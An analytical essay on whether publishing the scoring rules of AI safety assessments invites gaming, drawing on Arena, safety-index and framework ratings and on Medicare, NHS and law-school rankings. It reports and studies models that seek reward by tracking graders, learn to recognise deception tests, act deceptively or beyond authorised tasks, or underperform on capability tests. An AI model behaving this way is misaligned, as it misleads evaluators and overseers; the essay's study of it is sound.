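Weights are harder to test because a model doesn't face the same choices as its developer. The developer in the worked example had to decide whether to put its units into refusals or into preventing sabotage. During a test, a model can usually both refuse a harmful request and be honest about it. The weights affect its choice only when doing well on one component means doing badly on another.

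The task with the broken promise creates such a conflict, but the beliefs tested in that experiment were that the grader rewarded either task completion or honesty, which is like giving one of them all the weight. A finer test would give both components some weight. Suppose that breaking a promise gains 20 points for task completion and loses 10 for honesty. If task completion has a weight of 0.3 and honesty 0.7, breaking the promise adds 6 points to the combined score and takes away 7, so a model that maximises the score will keep the promise. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, breaking it adds 8 points and takes away 6, so the model will break the promise.

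Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that describe the first set of weights and another on documents that describe the second, then vary how many points each task offers for breaking the promise. If the loss for honesty stays at 10 points, copies that calculate with the weights should make different choices only when the gain for task completion is between 15 and about 23 points. A model that has learned only that task completion now matters more would break promises more often across all the tasks.

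Such a test would need many attempts, because a small change in the weights may have a small effect. With about 300 attempts per copy, as in the broken-promise experiment, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points, if the rates are near 50%. Detecting a 5-point difference equally often would take about 1,600 attempts per copy. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, since two copies can differ by chance even when trained on the same documents.

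Finding that a model does not act on what it knows about the scoring would show only that the scoring weights don't need to be hidden from the model for now. The developer could still plan its training around them.

### Why random rules may favour reward-seeking

If a developer trains a model on many different scoring rules, the model may score best by working out which rule applies and doing whatever it rewards. That could defeat the purpose of drawing the rule at random, which is to stop a model or its developer from concentrating on one component.

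Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Seeking reward could be one such trait. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to encourage it, because a model that tracks the grader's preferences scores well on many kinds of task. Varied training may encourage it more. With the same amount of computing, each task a developer adds leaves less practice for the others, so a habit that helps with only one task gets less reinforcement, while one that helps with all of them gets as much as before.

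A trait can spread in this way even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, where successful attempts multiply in proportion to their reward, the equation is

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get higher rewards. Suppose half of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the trait's share rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. The paper's simulation of a simple system confirms that traits linked to reward spread even when the reward formula doesn't mention them. A trait that doesn't appear in any attempt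 can't spread, even if it would be useful.

The same calculation applies to random rules. Suppose a model starts with two equally common habits. One is to refuse readily, which earns an average reward of 0.8 under a rule that favours refusals and 0.4 under a rule that penalises them. The other is to work out what the current grader rewards, which earns 0.7 under either rule because the model sometimes guesses wrong. If the developer trains on the first rule alone, refusing readily earns more, and after ten rounds the model works out what the grader rewards in only about 21% of attempts. If the developer uses both rules equally often, refusing readily earns an average of 0.6, and after ten rounds the model works out what the grader rewards in about 82% of attempts.

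These figures are invented, and they assume the model can tell which rule is in force. If the training material names the rule or hints at it, a reward-seeking model can adapt each time. If the rule is drawn after the attempt and the model has no clue which it will be, the model can respond only to the average of the rules. Varying the rule then gives no extra advantage to a model that studies the grader.

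An assessor's lottery normally takes place after training has finished, so the draw itself doesn't train the model. The risk arises when a developer prepares for the draw by training the model on every rule on the published list. Højmark and colleagues explain why adding more kinds of training may not solve the problem. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts each grader's preferences gets as much reward as a model that shares its developer's intentions, so training doesn't favour the latter. The developer could reduce the risk by removing from its training tasks any sign of which rule will apply, or by rewarding good results on all components at once.

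## Do developers aim at the score or at safety?

It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a developer is training for the weights. In the worked example, the developer raised refusals by 28 points and left the sabotage score at 40. An outsider who saw only that result couldn't rule out that the developer had found a better way to train refusals that year and no good way to reduce sabotage.

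Bunching just above a cut-off is stronger evidence that developers are aiming at the score. EuroSafeAI's index gives an A to models that score at least 80 points. If a dozen models scored 80 or 81 and hardly any scored 78 or 79, their developers had probably worked to reach 80, although the last few points could still be real improvements. Another warning sign is a developer that tests many versions in private and publishes only the best result.

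A change in the rule would provide better evidence than any of these. Suppose an assessor doubles the weight on a sabotage test, and developers' scores on it then rise faster than their scores on a similar test that doesn't count. The new weight would be the most likely cause. The evidence so far is less direct, and the most detailed part concerns a capability ranking.

### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

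Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10, and academic labs tested none.

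Choosing the best of several results raises the score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. If the luck follows a bell curve,

expected best score = true score + m × s

where *s* is the standard deviation of the error and *m* depends on the number of versions. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for 27. Arena's scores often have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which makes *s* about 10. A developer with 27 identical versions could therefore expect to gain about 20 points.

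Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they tried this themselves. They submitted the same small model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical models was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from that error.

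The two sides disagree far more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it. One passage of their paper puts it at about 100 points for 10 versions, and another at about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and expects even that to disappear as new votes come in.

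Much of this disagreement comes from treating luck and real differences as one thing. Suppose the 27 versions differ in how well voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 22, and the best one will be about 45 points above the average. On average, 36 of those points reflect a real difference, and the other 9 are luck that would disappear if the version were scored again with new votes.

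Arena regards the remaining gain as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the developer has found the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the most accurate or the safest. Singh and colleagues note that developers often finish training with several versions that are about equally good overall but strong at different tasks. Leaderboard scores can then determine which one the public gets.

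They also tested how much a developer could gain by training for the leaderboard. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Training aimed at a score should produce this pattern. The experiment shows that this kind of training works, but not that any company has done it. Arena also objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

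Singh and colleagues also criticise the policy itself, saying it was undisclosed and favoured a few companies. Arena replies that it published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may have models tested under them if there is capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model that Arena tested privately keeps a "preliminary" label after release until it receives enough new votes. A developer that wants a score just before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

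Developers may still test several versions privately, receive the results and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time, but Arena has done neither. The new label deals with luck, but a developer can still choose the version that best suits Arena's voters without disclosing how many it rejected.

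The same selection is easier to hide on safety tests. Arena knows how many versions each developer submits, but a developer can run a public refusal test on 27 versions using its own computers, and nobody outside the company will know. How often developers do this probably depends on what a good score is worth. A high place on Arena helps to sell a model, but it is less clear that a good safety score does.

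### Scoring what developers promise

A developer's safety framework describes how the company will find and limit the worst risks from its models. These frameworks would be easy to game, because a company can rewrite one without changing a model. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risks, scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria.

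Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. A passing mention scores 10%, a moderately detailed commitment 50% and an exemplary one 100%. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The researchers weight the criteria by importance within four areas, and each area counts for a quarter of the total.

| Area | Median developer | Best provisions from any developer |
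|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. As the last column shows, a developer that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median.

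A developer could raise its score considerably through governance alone. One at the median in every area would score about 18%. If it copied the best governance provisions and changed nothing else, it would score about 32%, just behind OpenAI, which is second with 33%. Those provisions include a risk committee of senior managers, yearly outside audits and protection for staff who report problems. They could make a company safer, but Stelling and colleagues score the commitment, not whether the company keeps it. They give the example of xAI, which promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

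SaferAI, the assessor, helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 20%, and got 90% for both its risk committee and its external audits. This suggests that knowing what an assessor looks for helps a developer score well, though one case can't show whether the advice improved G42's safety or only its document.

Most developers had left these points unclaimed, which is evidence that they don't aim hard at such ratings. They may not care much about the score, or they may find the promises expensive to keep. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A vague promise loses points with SaferAI, but it is harder to prove in court that a company broke it. A company that cares more about the fine than the rating will therefore write "may consider",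 even if it intends to act.

### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers outcomes as well as documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence and give each developer a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert grades every domain. The institute averages the grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades. In July 2026, Anthropic came first of nine developers with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

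Developers can see the indicators but not all the weights, because each expert decides how much each indicator matters. They know that the six domains count equally, even though Safety Frameworks has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If the experts weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each Safety Frameworks indicator would count for 1/24 of the overall score and each Information Sharing indicator for 1/60.

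Some indicators are easy to satisfy without making an existing model safer. A developer can improve its record on Information Sharing by answering the institute's survey or endorsing the institute's statement against building superintelligence too soon.

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed ways for developers to raise their scores with "relatively modest effort". It advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. A year later, the institute found that only Anthropic had followed the advice. More developers answered the index's survey, with three doing so in summer 2025 and five in each of the next two editions, although xAI stopped answering in 2026. If these companies were competing hard for the grade, more of them would probably have published a document they had already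 written or could easily write.

Comparing editions can also test whether developers improve their documents faster than their models' behaviour. The Safety Frameworks domain depends mostly on documents, while the Current Harms domain depends more on outcomes, such as benchmark results. The table covers the seven developers that appear in all three editions. The 2026 edition gives only letter grades for each domain, so the table converts every letter to the American grade-point scale, where B is 3, C is 2, D is 1 and F is 0.

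| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 1.13 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| Current Harms | 1.76 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Risk Assessment | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.27 |
| Existential Safety | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.63 | 1.53 | 1.14 |
| Information Sharing | 2.00 | 2.11 | 1.81 |

At first sight, the two 2025 editions support the suspicion. The average for frameworks rose by a third of a grade point, while the average for current harms fell by slightly more. The unrounded scores moved in the same directions, rising by 0.51 for frameworks and falling by 0.35 for current harms.

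But the panel seems to have changed how it graded frameworks too. DeepSeek had no safety framework in either edition, yet its unrounded score in that domain rose from 0 to 0.55, while the five developers that did have frameworks gained only 0.42 on average. The apparent rise may therefore reflect a change in grading more than better frameworks.

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that two experts joined the panel, bringing it to eight. Under Current Harms, the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks, because it couldn't repeat them on newer models, and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. Under Information Sharing, it added three indicators on voluntary commitments. The fall in Current Harms scores could come partly from the new tests and partly from real changes, such as Anthropic's decision to start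 training on users' conversations by default.

Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, both averages rose by just 0.03. By summer 2026, Current Harms also covered serious incidents and military use, and the experts marked some developers down for these despite good benchmark results. The panel had also changed again. The three editions don't show that scores based on documents rise faster than scores based on outcomes. The institute could test this by asking its current panel to regrade the old evidence without telling them which edition it came from.

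The Index also shows why an assessor might want the vagueness of expert judgement. If seven people privately decide what matters, nobody can calculate the easiest way to get a B. But it is also hard to tell whether a grade changed because the developer acted differently or because the panel judged differently.

### Cut-offs that developers set for themselves

In a typical framework, the developer promises extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. The developer chooses that level, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has reached it, so nobody can hide the rule from the developer. The developer can also avoid reaching the level by raising it, which takes less effort than changing the model or the score.

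Insiders usually make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI's leaders can decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions, and the board approves changes to the policy. The cut-offs are often too vague to test. All 12 developers scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them.

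xAI offers the clearest case of a cut-off disappearing. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber-attacks. The final framework came out in August without them. It did contain some other numerical limits. The timing looks bad for xAI, but doesn't prove that Grok 4's results caused the change.

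According to the Future of Life Institute, four larger developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous level. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One argument for this is that one company's pause may do little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But if every developer waits for the others to pause, none will pause when its model reaches a cut-off.

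Changing a cut-off can be reasonable, especially if the developer set it before anyone knew how to test for the danger. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers should publish a list of changes with reasons, because outsiders otherwise can't tell a correction from a weakened commitment. A rating may not show the difference either. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B− in the same edition of the Index that criticised the company for weakening its pledge. The experts liked the framework's detail, and the overall grade didn't show how strongly some of them objected to the change.

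A developer can also leave the cut-off unchanged but report a result that looks further from it than it really is. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI development, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated the acceleration. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI.

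An understated figure could mean that the company was trying to stay below its own threshold, that it mismeasured something difficult, or that its progress sped up between August and October. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could see that evidence, which is a good argument for giving an outside assessor access even when the public can't have it.

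### Developers that accepted a bad result

On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In an amended filing for its planned share sale, it said it had based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A company determined to stay below the threshold could have argued that its expectations were too uncertain to count.

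This is evidence that Anthropic doesn't always choose the most convenient reading of its own rules. But METR had just published an unwelcome estimate, and companies that mislead investors in such filings risk being sued, so outside pressure may have mattered as much as Anthropic's own caution. That would still be encouraging for an assessor, which can apply outside pressure even though it can't give a company good intentions.

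OpenAI gave up something more concrete, the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had written the standards and run the tests, so it could have lowered the standards or looked for an easier test. Instead, it accepted a delay in a very competitive market.

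The decision shows that an internal standard can stop a launch, but we learn less from it about the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. If OpenAI used the failed tests to find and fix the causes of deception, the delay made the product safer. If it trained several versions and released the first one that passed, some of the improvement could be luck, as with the private versions on Arena. Testing the chosen model on questions that weren't used to choose it would remove most of that luck, but it wouldn't show whether the model had merely learned to recognise tests of deception.

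In both cases, the developer acted as if it cared about more than its score, but this doesn't show that developers put safety first whenever the two conflict. The public learns about a shelved model because the developer or a journalist reveals it, while a developer that quietly weakens a test before the results come in leaves much less to report.

### Being below a legal line and aiming below it

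Some laws use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of how dangerous it could be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26, counting later fine-tuning. A developer can reduce both its legal duties and its training costs by keeping a model below the threshold.

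Many of Anthropic's models fall below the Californian line. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He also wrote that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

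This doesn't show that Anthropic aimed below the line. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which let a developer get the same result with less computation. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. A model that needed 2 × 10^26 operations last year would be matched this year by one that needed about 0.67 × 10^26, which would fall below the line without anyone trying to avoid the law.

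Anthropic would also gain little by keeping some of its models below the line. Under SB 53, training one model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a "frontier developer", although some duties apply only to the models above the line. Anthropic already publishes long safety reports on its main models, and a model just below 10^26 operations would still be far above the EU's threshold. A company that was deliberately keeping models below a legal line would also have little reason to draw attention to it.

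If developers were aiming to stay under the law's threshold, models might cluster at 0.9 × 10^26 operations, with very few at 1.1 × 10^26. A developer might stop a training run just short of the threshold even though more training would have been profitable, or move some of the work into steps that the law doesn't count. Internal plans might change soon after the law passed. "Fewer than 10^26" is compatible with all of this, but also with models that used a tenth of that amount.

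The clustering test won't work on public estimates if those estimates are usually too high. A 30% overestimate would move a model from 0.9 × 10^26 to almost 1.2 × 10^26, which would hide the clustering. Regulators would need developers' own figures for each model, and records of runs that the developers cut short.

A threshold based on training computation becomes a worse measure of danger as training methods improve, even if no developer is deliberately staying below it. Lowering the threshold each year would keep capable models covered, but regulators would have to know how fast the methods were improving. Adding a capability test would measure danger more directly, but it would give developers and their models a reason to do badly on it.

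## What happened when insurers, hospitals and law schools knew the formula

Health insurers, hospitals and law schools have been publicly rated for much longer than AI developers. The raters also changed their rules during that time, which may make it possible to identify the effects of disclosure.

### Medicare's preset cut-offs

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays private insurers to cover those who choose a Medicare Advantage plan. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gives each insurer's contract between one and five stars. The 2015 rating combined 33 measures of health coverage and 13 of drug coverage, such as how many members had cancer screening or kept taking their prescribed medicines. The measures' weights are public. According to CMS's *Advance Notice of Methodological Changes for Calendar Year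 (CY) 2016* (2015), a contract with four stars had 5 percentage points added to the local benchmark that determines its payments, while one with three and a half stars got no increase.

From the 2011 ratings, CMS also announced in advance what score would earn four stars on some measures. By 2015 it did so for 22 of the 33 health measures and five of the 13 drug measures. For most of the others, an algorithm sorted that year's scores into groups and put the cut-offs in the gaps between them, so insurers couldn't know the cut-offs until the scores were in.

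For 2016, CMS abolished preset cut-offs and set every cut-off from that year's scores. Its main reason was accuracy. With a fixed cut-off of 80%, a contract at 79.4% gets three stars and one at 80.1% gets four, although the difference may mean nothing. CMS also argued that preset cut-offs held back improvement, and compared the share of contracts that improved on measures with and without them. The figures below come from CMS's *Summary of Comments to the Star Ratings Request for Comments*, which followed a consultation in late 2013, and its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2016 Medicare Advantage Capitation Rates* (2015).

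| Analysis | Type of measure | Improved, with preset cut-offs | Improved, without preset cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 2013 consultation | Health | 31.7% (23 measures) | 52.3% (8 measures) |
| After the 2013 consultation | Drugs | 21.0% (5 measures) | 56.0% (5 measures) |
| 2015 ratings | Health | 28% (20 measures) | 51% (9 measures) |
| 2015 ratings | Drugs | 24% (5 measures) | 63% (5 measures) |

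The gap is large and appears every time. One plausible reason is that an insurer that has safely passed a known cut-off has less to gain from doing better. But CMS didn't assign preset cut-offs to measures at random, so the two groups of measures may have differed in other ways.

CMS concedes that the age of the measures may explain part of the gap, because those with preset cut-offs tended to be older. It also notes that insurers had reported some of the measures without preset cut-offs, such as whether members take their medicines, for at least five years. This weakens the age explanation but doesn't rule it out, because "some" could mean a minority of those measures.

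A measure's age matters mostly because older measures may be close to their maximum. Suppose insurers screen 90% of eligible members for one disease and 60% for another. Halving the number they miss would add 5 percentage points to the first measure and 20 to the second. CMS's comparison doesn't account for each measure's starting level.

Sample size could also produce a gap, because the 2015 figures count only statistically significant improvements. A measure at 75% has to rise by about 6 points to count if it is based on a sample of 400 members a year, but a rise of less than 1 point is enough if it is based on the pharmacy claims of 20,000 members. The measures of medicine-taking use claims and were among those without preset cut-offs.

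The two analyses also cover largely the same measures, so the second only weakly confirms the first. Each percentage is based on hundreds of contracts, but the comparison is between nine measures and 20, or between five and five. One unusual measure among five can move their average by 10 points.

Removing the cut-offs created a better test. If the cut-offs had been holding insurers back, improvement should have sped up on the measures that lost them, compared with the measures that never had them. According to McKinsey's *Assessing the 2016 Medicare Advantage Star ratings*, the enrolment-weighted average rose from 3.92 to 4.03 stars in the first ratings under the new method, mainly because plans performed better and not because the method had changed. But those ratings relied heavily on data from 2014, and CMS had confirmed the change only that spring, so insurers had hardly had time to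 respond. An overall average also can't separate the two kinds of measure.

### The insurers' case for targets

Most commenters opposed the proposal in 2013. They told CMS that known cut-offs helped them set goals, track progress during the year and change course when something wasn't working. Some suggested basing each year's cut-offs on the previous year's data, so that the numbers would be recent and known. Others later pointed to their contracts with doctors, because an insurer that wants to pay a clinic extra for reaching four stars on blood pressure needs a number to write into the contract.

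CMS answered that insurers could set their own benchmarks and should push doctors towards the highest achievable quality rather than an artificial minimum. The argument continued long afterwards. *Opportunities to Strengthen the Medicare Advantage Star Ratings Program*, by Elevance Health, one of the largest insurers, points out that CMS uses performance thresholds to drive improvement in its other programmes.

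Both sides could be right about different insurers. A cut-off at 80% gives an insurer at 77% a definite target, but gives one at 88% less reason to improve. CMS could have checked this by comparing improvement among contracts above and below each cut-off, but it averaged all the contracts together.

The change also hid less than it seems to, because CMS published how past cut-offs had moved and encouraged insurers to use them as a guide. An insurer could usually guess the next cut-off to within a few points. When CMS reran the 2015 ratings without preset cut-offs, 83% of contracts kept the same overall rating, 7% gained half a star and 10% lost half a star. That calculation assumes insurers would have behaved the same way without preset cut-offs, but it suggests that the exact cut-offs mattered little to most of them.

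### Star ratings in English hospitals

The English NHS tied much harsher consequences to its targets. From 2001 to 2005, the government rated each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services) from zero to three stars. The rating used about 50 targets, but a few mattered most. A trust that missed those risked getting no stars, and its chief executive risked losing their job.

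Reported performance improved sharply, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). The number of patients who had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005. The share of patients who spent over four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Of 17 trusts with comparable data, one met this target in the year to March 2000 and 14 met it in the year to March 2005.

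The ambulance figures are the best evidence about the cause, because they show that knowing the target did little until a bad result carried a penalty. Managers had known the eight-minute target since 1996, yet for years most of them missed it. Wales set the same target but had no star ratings, and its response rate stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared waits for planned admissions in England with those in Scotland, which had a similar health service without the English regime. They subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English ones and found that England had improved more, whether they used published or unpublished data. OHE (2016) puts the effect at a drop of 6 or 7 percentage points in the share of patients waiting over six months. This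 is good evidence that the combination of public targets, public shaming and the threat of dismissal worked, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### How hospitals gamed the targets

Bevan and Hood's *What's measured is what matters* (2006) collects the evidence of gaming. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer, but in the altered records it jumped just below eight minutes and dropped just above. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50% across trusts, and a trust could improve its figures by classifying calls differently.

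Some emergency departments brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of arrival. One hospital trust met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

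Patients' accounts give a rough check on the emergency figures. In 2004/05, trusts reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier. Patients had no star rating to protect, so this 8-point rise suggests that part of the improvement was real. The 19-point gap between the trusts' figure and the survey's in 2004/05 suggests that the official figures overstated the hospitals' performance.

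In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. The lower figure comes from spot checks that found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of 41 trusts. Not all the gaming they describe was a response to star ratings. Auditors reported in 2001 that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, but three of the nine had been doing it for three years or more, since before the ratings existed.

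Other researchers looked for harm across the whole system and didn't find it. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts and found large gains on the four-hour target between 2003 and 2006, with no sign of the side effects critics predicted. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* found that cutting waits for planned treatment had not harmed care that was monitored less closely or patients' health when they left hospital. Propper and Sutton, in *Do Waiting time targets work?*, add that waits that were already shorter, which weren't the focus of the policy, also fell.

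These results are compatible with the individual cases. If one hospital in ten neglects its follow-up appointments, the national average may barely change even though those patients are badly harmed. Some gaming also doesn't appear in the statistics at all. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and others of English hospitals between 2006 and 2009, when star ratings had ended but waiting targets remained. Official waits fell sharply, but total waits did not, because patients spent longer having tests and consultations before they joined the official list. Propper and colleagues counted only people on the list, so their method would have missed any such delay, though the Marques study doesn't show that there was one in the earlier period they examined.

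A good rating was also weak evidence of quality in areas it didn't measure. Bevan and Hood cite research that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

### Law schools and the U.S. News formula

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990, and for most of that time its published weights hardly changed. Reputation among academics, lawyers and judges counted for 40%, the selectivity of admissions for 25%, graduates' employment for 20%, and resources such as teaching staff for 15%. The ranking had no government backing, but applicants and employers followed it closely, so a school that fell could lose its best students.

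For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school staff about how their schools responded to rankings. Schools moved scholarship money from poorer applicants to those with high scores on the LSAT, the admissions test. They sent expensive brochures to the academics who voted on reputation. Some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which counted as employment, or placed applicants with low scores in part-time programmes, which the formula ignored.

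The details of the formula mattered as much as the weights. Selectivity depended on the median LSAT score and the median undergraduate grade, so a school needed only just over half its students to be strong on each measure. In a class of 100, 51 students with high scores and 51 with high grades are enough to raise both medians, even if only two students have both. The University of Illinois admitted some of its own undergraduates with excellent grades on condition that they did not take the LSAT, which raised the median grade without lowering the median LSAT score. An investigation in 2011 found that the law school had also reported false figures for several entering classes.

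*U.S. News* closed one of these routes in 2009, when it began counting part-time students. Schools could still admit a small first-year class with high scores and fill the empty places a year later with transfer students, whose scores didn't count.

A much bigger revision followed in 2023, after Yale, Harvard and other leading schools had refused to supply data. Graduates' employment and their results on the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, rose to 58% of the total. Reputation fell to 25%, selectivity to 10% and resources to 7%. A school therefore gains much less than it used to by admitting students for their test scores. But *U.S. News* also gave full credit to long-term fellowships that schools pay for themselves, which Yale had complained were undervalued when they were in public-interest work. This change lets a rich school raise its employment rate by funding fellowships for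 its own graduates.

Cause is harder to establish for the law schools than for the NHS. Staff said in interviews that they had acted because of the ranking, which is convincing evidence of motive, but the interviews don't show how common each practice was. *U.S. News* ranked almost every accredited school, so there was no comparison group. The first ranking under the 2023 method used data on 2021 graduates, so it couldn't reflect any response to the new weights.

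### Schemes that hid part of the rule

None of the three schemes randomised its weights or kept them secret for long. Medicare came closest to hiding a cut-off. The change log in CMS's *Medicare 2016 Part C & D Star Rating Technical Notes* (2015) shows that the agency added the 2016 cut-offs on 2 September 2015. That was about five weeks before it released the ratings and long after doctors had provided most of the care. Insurers could no longer aim for exactly 80%, but they still knew which measures counted three times as much as others.

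The NHS held back its exact formula for the first two years, and Bevan and Hood believe that greater openness afterwards made gaming worse. They can't show this with figures because nobody systematically audited the data in either period. Gaming that inspectors found in 2003 may have started earlier, when nobody was checking for it. The Federal Reserve kept its stress-test models secret for longer than either scheme hid anything, but no one measured how much gaming that prevented.

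The older schemes therefore show that people game public formulas, without showing how much less they would have gamed hidden ones.

### What carries over to AI

An assessor of AI developers can't safely copy Medicare's method of finding cut-offs in the scores themselves, because there are too few developers. CMS rates hundreds of contracts and the NHS rated about 600 organisations, but the AI Safety Index covers only nine developers. Suppose nine models score 31, 33, 35, 36, 52, 54, 55, 57 and 58 on not sabotaging tasks. The obvious gap is between 36 and 52, so five models would pass, although none comes near the 70 that the assessor in the worked example requires. CMS objected to preset cut-offs partly because every contract could fall below them, but an assessor of a dangerous technology needs to be able to fail everyone. A developer could also shift the gap by submitting several versions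 of one model. An insurer with hundreds of competitors couldn't shift it that way.

Small numbers also make it harder to learn from any change. Researchers could compare England with Scotland because each hospital treats patients in only one country. An AI developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so if the EU published its scoring weights and the United States hid its own, the developer would train one model with both in mind.

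An AI developer can also exploit a published rule, or probe a hidden one, much sooner than an insurer could. An insurer that guessed a cut-off wrongly in 2014 found out in the autumn of 2015. A developer can run a public refusal test on a new version of its model overnight and adjust the training the next day. CMS sets out its methods two or more years ahead so that insurers can plan, but an AI developer might release half a dozen models in that time.

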